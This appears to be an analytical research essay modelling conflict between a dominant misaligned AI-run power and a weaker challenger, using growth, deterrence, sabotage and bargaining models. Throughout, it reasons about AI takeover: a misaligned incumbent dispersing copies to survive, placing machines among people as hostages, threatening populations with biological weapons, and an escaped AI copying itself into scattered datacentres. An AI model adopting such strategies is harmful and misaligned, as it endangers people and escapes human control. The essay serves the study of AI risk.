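With yearly doublings and c = 5, a 10:1 ratio becomes 45:1 in three years.

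If the incumbent puts its whole surplus into the attack and stops growing, the challenger shrinks to nothing after log2(1/(1 − c/R)) doubling times. The table assumes a doubling time of one year and ignores any weapons either side already has.

| Cost-exchange ratio | Share of surplus to hold flat, 10:1 | Time to destroy, 10:1 | Share of surplus to hold flat, 100:1 | Time to destroy, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
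| 1 | 10% | 8 weeks | 1% | 5 days |
| 5 | 50% | 1 year | 5% | 4 weeks |
| 9 | 90% | 3.3 years | 9% | 7 weeks |
| 20 | not possible | not possible | 20% | 4 months |
| 90 | not possible | not possible | 90% | 3.3 years |

When the cost-exchange ratio c is greater than the resource ratio R, attacking slows the incumbent's growth more than the challenger's, and the incumbent does better to leave its rival alone. Factories have rarely been expensive enough to destroy for c to exceed R. At the invented prices used earlier for different kinds of target, c was 0.02 for an exposed factory and 1 for a factory split among fifty sites, so an incumbent with a 10:1 resource advantage could suppress either with a tenth of its surplus or less.

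A challenger that grows faster is harder to suppress, because there is more new industry to destroy each year. The condition for suppression becomes c < R × Tc/Ti. If the challenger doubles in six months and the incumbent in twelve, the threshold falls from 10 to 5 at a resource ratio of 10:1, and from 100 to 50 at 100:1. Protection is less effective than it seems, because it uses output that could have gone to growth. If burying its factories took half the challenger's output, burial would have to more than double the resources needed to destroy each factory before the incumbent had to use more resources overall.

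The challenger can likewise stop the incumbent from growing if its own cost-exchange ratio is below 1/R, which is 0.1 at 10:1 and 0.01 at 100:1. At a ratio of 0.02 for attacks on exposed factories, this would take a fifth of the challenger's surplus at 10:1 and twice its surplus at 100:1. The ratio may be lower still for chip plants, so even a challenger at 100:1 might be able to stop the incumbent from making new chips. If both sides' factories can be destroyed at such low ratios, the challenger's own would last only days under attack, so it would have to strike first or hide them.

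### Hidden factories

Hiding changes the condition, because the incumbent can only destroy what it has found. Suppose it finds each hidden site at random, after 1/δ years on average, and destroys it immediately. The hidden base then grows at the rate g − δ, so it keeps growing if the average site stays hidden for longer than 1/g years. That threshold is seventeen months if industry doubles yearly, nine months if it doubles every six months, and about six weeks if it doubles monthly. R affects this condition only through the number of satellites, drones and spies that the incumbent can use to search.

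A hidden base can survive this way and still fall further behind. If both bases would double every year without losses, but the hidden base's sites last three years on average, the hidden base doubles only about every two years. If the incumbent grows undisturbed, a 10:1 ratio widens to about 53:1 in five years.

The value of c should also include the resources the incumbent spends on searching. Suppose destroying a year's new factories takes resources worth four times as much as the factories, and finding them takes another seven times. The total of 11 is too much at 10:1 but easily manageable at 100:1. Searching a given area takes about the same resources however little is hidden there, so the search takes more resources per factory when the challenger is small. But the incumbent's surplus grows every year, so the same search uses a smaller share of it.

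Growth makes a base harder to hide. A challenger with a hundredth of today's world industry would use about as much energy as Spain, and nearly all of it would end up as heat that a satellite could detect. Each doubling in size would double the heat and add mines, power lines and traffic between sites. A hidden base might survive for years if it stayed small, but a challenger trying to close a 100:1 gap would have to grow more than a hundredfold without being found.

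## Can weapons of mass destruction make unequal powers equal?

A challenger that can neither hide its factories nor outgrow the incumbent might still survive if the incumbent would suffer too much damage in destroying it. Small countries have used nuclear weapons for this purpose. In a conventional war, an army has to defeat the enemy's forces before it can wreck the enemy's cities, and the richer side has the advantage throughout. A nuclear missile can destroy a city without first defeating an army, so the poorer side doesn't have to match its opponent's arsenal. It needs a *second-strike force*, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage.

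### How many warheads are enough?

Suppose the challenger owns N warheads. A share s of them survives the incumbent's first strike, and a share p of the survivors gets past its defences. The number that arrives is

N × s × p

The table starts with 300 warheads. The last column shows how many the challenger would need if deterring the incumbent took 20 arriving warheads.

| Share surviving a first strike | Share passing defences | Arriving, out of 300 | Needed for 20 to arrive |
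|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 120 | 50 |
| 10% | 80% | 24 | 250 |
| 10% | 10% | 3 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.6 | 10,000 |

The formula does not include the resource ratio R, but a richer incumbent can lower s and p, which moves the challenger down the table.

Far fewer than twenty arriving warheads may be enough to deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggest that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a single major city to do so. If one warhead is enough to deter, even the last row is dangerous for the attacker, because an average of 0.6 arriving means a 45 percent chance that at least one does, assuming the warheads survive or fail independently.

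The chance that some warheads survive depends on how they are grouped. A single submarine can carry up to 200. If a challenger has four submarines and the incumbent has a 95 percent chance of sinking each, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one escapes. But if the incumbent relies on one method of tracking, it will probably find either all four or none, and the chance of an escape falls toward 5 percent.

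*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. Let V be the value of disarming the rival, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance that the strike prevents any retaliation. Leaving out the cost of the attack itself, striking pays if

V > D × (1 − π) / π

For an attack with a 10 percent chance of success to break even, the prize must be worth nine times the damage. At 50 percent, the prize must equal the damage. At 81 percent, which is the chance of sinking all four submarines, the prize need only be worth 23 percent of the damage.

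### Small nuclear powers

Two pairs of nuclear rivals are at least as unequal as the running cases. India's economy is about ten times the size of Pakistan's, and the American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, and India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan, a rare case of conventional war between nuclear powers, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The fighting stopped without India attempting conquest. North Korea has perhaps fifty warheads and keeps building new missiles, and nobody has tried to stop it by force.

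In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that the "balance of nerves" decides contests between nuclear powers more than the balance of power, because the side that cares more about the issue will run a higher risk of nuclear war. He pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can do little to coerce Russia on matters that Russia considers vital.

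Nuclear threats are much less effective on lesser matters. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none. Ukraine has struck deep inside Russia, which also has nuclear weapons. North Korea's survival is also weaker evidence that nuclear weapons protect weak states than it looks, because the country survived for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, with China as an ally and Seoul within range of its artillery.

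Small powers are most vulnerable to attack before their weapons are ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, report that American leaders seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. An AI challenger with one percent of today's world output could afford an arsenal, since North Korea has built one with an economy less than a thirtieth that size, but it would also have to finish the arsenal before the incumbent noticed or decided to act.

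### Would advanced AI undo this?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an AI-enabled military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Amadori and colleagues quote passages in which he expected better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. At today's prices, a thousand SM-3 interceptors would cost 300 times as much as a $100 million missile, so his forecast depends on one side's industry growing explosively while the other's does not.

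Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities) gives a decisive military advantage only if it arrives as a very fast leap and also breaks nuclear deterrence. They add that a rival who expected both would have a reason to attack before the superintelligence project finished.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani distinguish three ways an attacker could prevent a second strike: destroy all the defender's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the launch order, or stop the missiles in flight. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable. Software can search satellite images for launcher trucks far faster than human analysts, but the defender can string netting over roads, build decoys and drive at night. During parts of the Cold War the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well, but never well enough to be sure of sinking them all. Cutting communications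 may not help either, because British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders in case the country has been destroyed.

The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A disarming strike happens once and nobody can rehearse it, so no amount of intelligence can supply the test data needed to show whether it would work. Some choices are also unpredictable in practice. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI can't know the choice before the order goes out. A challenger could choose hiding places in the same way. Fearon adds that even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons delivered by other means.

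Much of this argument depends on the attacker's caution. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to have located every Chinese warhead. Human leaders might demand near certainty, but an AI incumbent might act on a computed 90 percent chance.

The strongest recent argument against the idea that nuclear weapons can make unequal powers equal is about cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than impossible. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is engineering and paperwork. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence is hopeless. If only the leading country's costs fall, and its interceptors now cost $100,000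 each, defence becomes cheap.

According to Pimpale, the weaker side then has three options. It can build more weapons, but each one costs more to build than the leader spends to defeat it. It can sabotage the leader's AI programme, which works only if done early. Or it can seek a treaty, which the leader has little reason to sign.

Pimpale has countries of comparable size in mind. A much richer side can break Nitze's rule and still win the race. Even at Pimpale's starting prices, an incumbent with a 10:1 resource advantage would have just enough to keep up with the challenger's missiles, and one with a 100:1 advantage could do so easily. A lead in technology would make it easier for either incumbent. Deterrence between unequal AI powers therefore looks weaker than the Cold War record suggests, even if Fearon is right about rivals of similar size.

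Fast research and industrial growth could also defeat the countermeasures. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI speeds up research, a rival could find a way to counter such a weapon before it enters service. An industrial base that doubled every year would grow about 2,000-fold in those eleven years. Lalwani concedes that a very fast rise in AI capability could change her conclusion.

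It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that an AI one step ahead may not dominate the one behind it, while an AI fifteen steps ahead might. A challenger that had stolen the leader's models, or that broke away as a copy of the leader, would start only a few steps behind.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike might make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts more weight on how hard it is for a country to make a promise that will bind it once it is ahead. Both problems would be worse for a challenger with few weapons, which might feel it had to use them before it lost them.

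### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that doesn't require a nuclear exchange, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no country tries to gain a monopoly on advanced AI because each expects its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could start with spying and secretly corrupting the AI's training, then move to open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the datacentre.

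They argue that a datacentre is an easy target. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would multiply construction time by three to five and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in.

Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is no obvious threshold for attacking, so each side would be almost paranoid about the other. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could also block the strike.

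Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Cold War stability came from each side's certainty that it could retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on each side's readiness to attack first. He would rather have both countries promise restraint and make their AI industries hard to destroy by dispersing, hiding and hardening them.

When a challenger faces an incumbent, the threshold is no longer ambiguous, because the incumbent already has its monopoly. But another of these objections becomes stronger, because the challenger would have to hit far more sites than its rival. If datacentres are in proportion to industry, the incumbent has ten for each of the challenger's at 10:1 and a hundred at 100:1, so mutual sabotage on equal terms would shut down the challenger first.

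Sabotage also works better against an AI still in training than against a finished one. Destroying the computers that are training a new model can set the project back by months or years, whereas a finished model can be running on other computers the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that an escaped AI might copy itself into scattered datacentres. The challenger could use sabotage to slow the incumbent's improvement, but could hardly expect to remove the incumbent that way.

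### An incumbent with no cities to lose

Most of the nuclear debate assumes that governments on both sides want to protect their people. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own behalf, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes in the same collection that AI systems may not be deterred from escalating the way humans are. Rendall and colleagues recognise that a superintelligence that escaped control might become the dominant power, but their paper is about how countries should avoid this.

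A misaligned AI incumbent might not care about losing a city, but it would presumably care about losing its factories and computers, which it could rebuild. A base that loses half its industry needs one doubling time to recover, and one that loses 90 percent needs 3.3 doubling times. If industry doubles every year, retaliation that destroys 90 percent of it would set the incumbent back 3.3 years.

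Threatening the AI's existence would be harder still. Suppose it keeps 500 copies of itself in separate places and each has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed. If the copies' fates are independent, there is a 99.3 percent chance that at least one survives. A surviving copy needs machines to run on and to rebuild with, so dispersal protects the AI better than it protects its control over the world.

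The incumbent may value only its continued control. Let q be the chance that the challenger would eventually take that control away if left alone, and let d be the share of its future that the incumbent would lose through retaliation. By the same reasoning as before, the incumbent does better by attacking if q is greater than d × (1 − π)/π. The table treats the 3.3 years of rebuilding as entirely lost.

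| What retaliation would do | Share of future lost | Attack pays if q exceeds: even chance of disarming | Attack pays if q exceeds: 90% chance of disarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of industry, AI plans 10 years ahead | 33% | 33% | 3.7% |
| Destroy 90% of industry, AI plans 1,000 years ahead | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.04% |
| Give an even chance of losing control | 50% | 50% | 5.6% |

An AI that plans far ahead would be almost impossible to deter by threatening damage it can repair. It would have reason to immediately attack any challenger with even a small chance of displacing it one day. Faster industrial growth makes deterrence even harder, because the same damage sets the AI back less.

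The challenger's best threat is therefore to the incumbent's control. Retaliation could endanger that control if the incumbent depended on human workers who might rebel once its forces were weakened, or if it consisted of several AIs, one of which might turn on the others. Losing its only advanced chip plants might also endanger its control, since it could run short of computers before it learned to build new ones. An incumbent without such weaknesses would have little to fear from retaliation once the challenger was gone.

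An incumbent AI with modest goals would be easier to deter, because it might prefer a safe half of the world to a gamble on all of it. An incumbent that overestimated the danger of the challenger's arsenal would also hold back. The challenger can't count on either, and it may know very little about what the incumbent wants.

### The hostage problem

An aligned challenger would also find it harder to make a believable threat, because it cares about the people and the living world that its weapons would endanger. Burning the incumbent's cities would kill the people it wants to rescue. If the incumbent thought there was only a one in ten chance that the challenger would carry out such a threat, the expected damage from retaliation would be a tenth of what it would be if retaliation were certain, and so would the prize needed to justify a first strike.

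Retaliation is also pointless once the challenger has been destroyed, because firing its remaining missiles saves nobody. Governments have tried to make the threat believable by taking the decision out of a leader's hands. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leadership was destroyed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An aligned AI might refuse to build such a system, because machines can fire by mistake. A 0.5 percent chance of an accidental launch each year means a 22 percent chance of at least one over fifty years.

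The incumbent can exploit this reluctance. Hendrycks and colleagues advise countries to build large datacentres away from cities, so that an attack on the computers would spare the population. A misaligned incumbent has a reason to put its most valuable machines among people instead. It can also threaten those people directly and demand that the challenger disarm. Biological and chemical weapons make the imbalance greater because they harm people but not machines. They would give the incumbent leverage over an aligned challenger without giving the challenger similar leverage over the incumbent.

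A misaligned challenger would have none of these scruples, so its threats would be easier to believe. With the same arsenal, it could therefore deter more effectively than a challenger that people would want to win.

Holding hostages gives the incumbent a reason to keep people alive, because hostages protect it only while they live. If the incumbent had already killed everyone, the challenger would be free to strike, though it would have far less to save.

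An aligned challenger could limit its threats to targets far from people, such as remote datacentres, chip plants and satellites. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe suits such a challenger better than nuclear weapons do, because it would be willing to carry out the sabotage. These threats require more accurate weapons, better information about the incumbent's sites and probably more successful hits, so they bring back some of the dependence on resources that nuclear weapons removed.

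### Deterring, surviving and dislodging

A few hidden copies of the challenger with a stockpile of chips might survive for decades without deterring anybody, but they would not be an industrial base. Deterrence protects more, including visible factories, but only if the incumbent values something the challenger can destroy.

Dislodging the incumbent is much harder than either, because the challenger has to do what the sceptics think a superpower can't do to its rivals. Suppose the incumbent has 1,000 essential sites at 10:1 and 10,000 at 100:1, one warhead destroys a site, and half of all warheads get through. Destroying 90 percent of the sites in a first strike then takes 1,800 warheads at 10:1 and 18,000 at 100:1. A deterrent that must land 20 warheads after losing 90 percent of its force needs 400 at either ratio, if the incumbent's defences are no better at 100:1.

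The larger numbers are physically possible, since the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. But after losing 90 percent of its industry, an incumbent that began 100 times larger than the challenger would still be 10 times larger, and one that began 10 times larger would be the same size. Either would probably have enough hidden weapons left to destroy the challenger's base, which was much smaller to begin with. So many explosions could also ruin harvests around the world, which rules out the plan for a challenger that wants to save people.

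Fearon expects even very advanced AI to add little to a country's ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival. That limit would protect the incumbent as much as the challenger. A standoff gives the challenger time to catch up, if it can, and the incumbent time to look for a way around the deterrent.

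## Do lessons from human wars apply to AI-run ones?

Most of the weaker sides that survived past wars faced opponents who had limited aims, had little commitment to the war, or feared a third country. An AI that runs most of the world may not be held back in any of these ways. Several factors that decided human wars could be absent from wars between AI-run powers, and most of those factors helped the weaker side.

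### Causes that disappear

Human armies usually give up long before the last soldier falls, which makes a strong army much easier to beat. Under Lanchester's square law, a challenger outnumbered 10:1 needs an effectiveness multiplier of 100 to destroy the incumbent's whole force. If the incumbent quits after losing a share f of its force, the challenger needs only

R² × (1 − (1 − f)²)

At 10:1, the challenger's machines must be 19 times as effective as the incumbent's forces if the incumbent quits after losing a tenth of them, and about 6 times if it quits after losing 3 percent, the share of its troops in Indochina that France lost at Dien Bien Phu. At 100:1, they must be 1,900 or about 590 times as effective. If the incumbent's machines keep fighting whatever their losses, the requirement rises to 100 times at 10:1 and 10,000 times at 100:1. The challenger's machines wouldn't panic either,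 but a much smaller force without that advantage still loses if it fights to the end.

War-weariness and domestic politics ended the American war in Vietnam and the French war in Algeria. An AI incumbent has no voters to turn against a war, so the weaker side loses one of its main hopes. The challenger also gains a little, because a base without people can't collapse from the kind of hunger and unrest that helped bring down Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918.

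The challenger would also have no foreign patrons, so its only remaining chance would be to turn parts of the incumbent's own base against it. If the incumbent runs the same software everywhere, a method that takes over one machine would work on all of them until the incumbent fixed the flaw. The incumbent might be able to take over the challenger's machines in the same way.

Training time shrinks because a trained AI can be copied. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on groups of AI systems, predicts that people will make many copies of any capable AI and connect them so that they share what they learn. A challenger could then lose machines without losing experience, whereas Japan had lost most of its veteran naval pilots by 1944 and had to send novices. But the incumbent gains more, because training no longer delays its mobilisation. The year or two in which a challenger at 10:1 could out-produce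 an unprepared incumbent would shrink to the time the incumbent's factories take to switch products.

### Causes that remain

The physical limits on war apply to machines as much as to people.

| Factor | Why machines still face it | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Mines, smelters and datacentres need power, and power stations are slow to add | Incumbent, which holds most land and fuel |
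| Materials | Some metals come from only a few deposits | Incumbent |
| Distance | Moving a force takes fuel, time and escorts | Challenger, if the incumbent has no factories nearby |
| Sensing | A weapon has to find its target | Challenger while it is small and hidden, incumbent once it can search everywhere |
| Attrition | Enemy fire destroys weapons and use wears them out | Incumbent, which can replace more of them |
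| Construction time | Concrete hardens no faster for a robot | Incumbent, which has more factories on the first day, though it also recovers more slowly from a strike |

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out that human armies weaken as they move away from home, and he sees no obvious equivalent for AI systems without territory. An AI-run industrial base does have territory, because its mines and power stations have fixed locations, so distance still matters in a war between two of them.

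### If each side can copy the other

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes an argument that seems to imply a small power can gain influence in proportion to its resources. In its example, a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of resources and humans control the other 99 percent. If the humans divide into 99 groups that each seek influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans should keep about 99 percent. The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

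Here the misaligned AI holds the large share, so the argument favors the incumbent. The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which covers games where all players have the same options and divide a fixed prize. A coalition with a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least that fraction of the prize on average if it knows what the others will do. It splits into k − 1 parts, each of which copies the other players. An incumbent with a 10:1 advantage (k = 11) can therefore secure at least 90.9 percent, and one with a 100:1 advantage (k = 101) at least 99 percent. The challenger can expect at most 9.1 or 1.0 percent, which equals its chance of winning a contest with a decisiveness exponent of 1.

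The challenger has no such guarantee. Taylor also proved that a coalition without a majority has no good general strategy. The proof uses a game in which each player names an action and those who named the most popular one split the prize. A majority can secretly agree on an action at random, and with 20 actions, an outsider guesses right one time in 20. A challenger at a 10:1 disadvantage then expects 0.45 percent of the prize instead of 9.1 percent, and one at 100:1 expects 0.05 percent. War resembles this game when the larger side can concentrate its forces at a place the smaller side can't predict. The challenger can count on its proportional share only if the incumbent's parts act separately.

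This also casts doubt on exponents below 1. With the 0.70 that Hwang estimated from older battles, a challenger with a tenth of the incumbent's resources wins 17 percent of the time. If the incumbent could fight as ten independent armies, each as strong as the challenger, that would fall to 9.1 percent. An AI that can divide and reunite its forces freely should do at least as well as ten separate armies, unless terrain or concealment gives the defender an edge.

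Copying also fails when a side can't understand what its rival is doing. Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on Christiano's essay, thought this would hurt aligned AI most. An AI that defers to its users inherits their mistakes, and a person may not be able to recognise a subtle strategy, let alone approve a copy of it. Christiano answered that users needn't approve each step. They could ask for something broad, such as influence that stays under their control, and let the AI judge which resources would provide it. This works if the AI is aligned and its users trust it with that much freedom. Dai suspected that users concerned about safety would give narrower instructions.

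The two also disagreed about how much patience matters. Christiano expected an AI that cares more about the distant future than people do to gain a one-time advantage, which wouldn't change the basic dynamics. Dai replied that a one-time loss could still be a large part of everything the future could hold. For a challenger, a continuing loss is eventually much worse than a one-time loss. If caution halves its resources once, a 10:1 disadvantage becomes 20:1 and stays there. If caution instead slows its doubling time from 12 months to 15 while the incumbent keeps doubling yearly, the ratio reaches 20:1 after five years and 40:1 after ten. Feeding a population is a continuing loss until the economy has grown so large that food hardly matters.

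Dai's remaining objection was that acting early may matter more than resources, because the first side to commit irreversibly can force the other to adapt. The incumbent has this advantage too, because it was there first.

### One AI the size of an economy

In human wars, larger sides were harder to coordinate. The Allied coalitions had to reconcile governments with different aims, and large firms and armies spend much of their effort managing themselves. Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI removes much of this difficulty. Firms gain from size by spreading fixed costs over more output, and monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost. But firms stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Employees hide information, pursue promotions and need supervisors. Copies of one AI with the same goals would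 have almost none of these problems, and Dai saw no efficiency reason why they shouldn't run the whole economy.

The challenger could also run itself this way, but it would gain less because its penalty was smaller to begin with. If output rose with the 1.1th power of an industrial base's size, a 10:1 advantage in machines would become 12.6:1 in output, and 100:1 would become 158:1. With an exponent of 1.2, the ratios would be 16:1 and 251:1. The real gain from size may be smaller, because most factories reach their most efficient size long before they make up a tenth of the world's industry. A challenger with only a hundredth of world industry would struggle more than one with a tenth, since it might have room for only one efficient chip plant.

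Dai's argument covers only the costs that come from clashing goals. Moving goods across an ocean still takes weeks, and a local controller still knows more about a broken furnace than a distant one. The argument also depends on the copies' goals staying the same.

### Could the smaller side still fight better?

Small armies have sometimes fought much better than large ones, partly because their opponents made mistakes, as the Iraqis did at 73 Easting. Two AIs that plan almost as well as possible would make few such mistakes, so most of the difference in skill would disappear. A chess program can beat an ordinary club player after giving up a rook, but it would lose almost every game it started a rook behind against an equally good program.

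If both sides are equally skilled, the challenger's remaining advantages are defence, concealment and the incumbent's unwillingness to use its full strength. This assumption is generous to the challenger, because the incumbent has a head start in research.

The case for an unskilled incumbent is that an AI might stop improving after it wins. Any AI that builds a more capable successor has to make sure the successor shares its goals, which is the same alignment problem that its human makers failed to solve. An incumbent that didn't trust its own solution might prefer to stay as it was. Suppose it froze its designs while the challenger doubled its effectiveness every year. Under the linear law, the challenger would offset a 10:1 disadvantage in 3.3 years and a 100:1 disadvantage in 6.6. Under the square law, it would need 6.6 and 13.3 years. For the challenger to catch up this way, the incumbent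 would have to ignore its improvements for all that time, even though it could copy captured machines without redesigning itself.

The incumbent might also distrust its own copies. Dictators have often weakened their armies to prevent coups, as Stalin did before he invaded Finland. If the incumbent used half its forces to watch the other half, a 10:1 advantage would become 5:1, and the multiplier the challenger needs under the square law would fall from 100 to 25. At 100:1, it would fall from 10,000 to 2,500. The incumbent would also lose much of the gain that Dai described, since its copies would again need supervisors.

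Finally, an incumbent that had defeated only humans would never have fought an equal. Goldstein notes that AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they trained on. A new tactic could defeat every copy of the incumbent's AI at once, though the incumbent could also send a fix to all of them at once. A challenger that broke away as a copy would have the same blind spots, while one with a different origin might find them sooner. These weaknesses could plausibly make the challenger a few times more effective, but are much less likely to make it 100 times more effective unless it wins before the incumbent can learn.

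### Why they might not fight

If both sides can foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that result and skip the war. This is the starting point of James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two players can divide $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if side A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides cA and cB as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

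p − cA and p + cB

Let A be the challenger, and let its chance of winning equal its share of resources. If war would cost it 5 percent of the prize, the ranges are:

| | 10:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Least the challenger would accept | 4.1% | almost nothing |
| Most the incumbent would give, if war costs it 5% | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| Most the incumbent would give, if war costs it 0.5% | 9.6% | 1.5% |

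At 100:1, the terms a challenger can get depend much more on the damage it can do than on its chance of winning. At 10:1, both matter, and the challenger can demand more if it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting than the incumbent does, as the weaker side does in the paradox of power. Goldstein, who applied Fearon's model to a war between AI and humanity, restricted it to AIs of roughly human power. People who step on an anthill don't negotiate with the ants, because they lose nothing by fighting them. A challenger at 100:1 whose factories are easy to find and destroy may be close to the ants' position.

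### Why talks might fail

Fearon identified private information and promises that nobody can enforce as the two main reasons rational rivals might fight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists both among seven factors that could lead AI systems into conflict or other failures.

Private information can lead to war because a side that doesn't know its opponent's limits has to guess what it will accept. Suppose an incumbent at 10:1 makes one final offer. War would cost it 2 percent of the prize, and it knows only that war would cost the challenger between 0 and 8 percent, with all values equally likely. Its best offer gives the challenger 6.1 percent, with a three in eight chance that the challenger fights instead. If war would cost the incumbent 8 percent or more, it would offer the full 9.1 percent and avoid war. An incumbent with lower war costs therefore accepts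 a greater risk of war. Powell (2006) calls this a trade-off between risk and return, since a better offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side that makes it.

The challenger can't solve this by announcing its true costs, because any challenger would claim that war would cost it little. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance against Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain of winning. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Telling the Russians this would have achieved little, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining Japan's war plan to them would have ruined it. The problem is even worse for a challenger that survives by hiding, because it can prove that its hidden missiles exist only by giving the incumbent information that helps to find them.

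Governments make their threats believable through costly actions. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making promises that voters would punish a leader for breaking. An AI challenger has no allies or voters, but it might be able to show its rival part of its own program. Two AIs with the same information should also reach the same estimate of who would win, probably more reliably than human generals would. Goldstein's main reasons to expect disagreement, such as the difficulty of measuring AI abilities and the differences between human and AI reasoning, apply less to two AIs, and least when the challenger began as a copy of its rival.

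Reputation could also make the incumbent refuse a deal it would otherwise accept. If one breakaway copy wins a tenth of the world by threatening war, others may try the same. Fearon thinks small nations such as Finland have sometimes fought losing wars to show that they are hard to conquer. An incumbent could similarly fight a wasteful war to show that rebellion isn't worthwhile.

Unenforceable promises may be the bigger obstacle. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim can't retaliate. No peaceful split holds if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. For example, if a first strike raised the incumbent's chance from 85 to 99 percent, peace could hold only if war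 would cost the two sides together at least 14 percent of the prize.

A challenger that is catching up creates a different problem. The incumbent might accept today's division, but it can't trust the challenger to accept the same division once it is stronger. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks now if

δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)²

where p1 and p2 are the rising side's chances of winning now and a year from now, δ is today's value of a prize that arrives a year late, and c is the declining side's cost of war, counted in years' worth of the whole prize. Let δ be 0.9, so that the whole future is worth ten years' prize, and suppose the challenger will go from 100:1 to 10:1 within a year. The incumbent then attacks unless war would cost it more than about seven years' worth of the prize. The result is this extreme partly because the model lets the rising side make every demand. But it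 doesn't require the incumbent to fear an attack. It is enough that the incumbent dislikes the peace it would later have to accept.

If the incumbent is pulling ahead instead, going from 10:1 to 100:1, the condition fails because the incumbent can offer enough this year to make up for what the challenger will lose later. But when the sides are fighting over industry, a large concession now would change who wins later, because factories build more factories. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. He adds that such disputes can be settled if the sides can trade in small enough steps. That is easier with steel and electricity than with the world's only advanced chip plant, which is hard to divide.

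Sudden jumps in strength are the hardest to bargain over, and Goldstein expects AI to produce them because new abilities can appear abruptly. He suggests capping growth in AI capabilities. A challenger might accept a cap in return for its survival, though it would have to stop trying to catch up.

By the same theory, a weak side that is rising should keep the peace and wait until it is stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway. In 1941 Japan faced an American oil embargo, so it had reason to doubt that its rise would continue. A challenger that depends on materials from the incumbent's territory would be in the same position.

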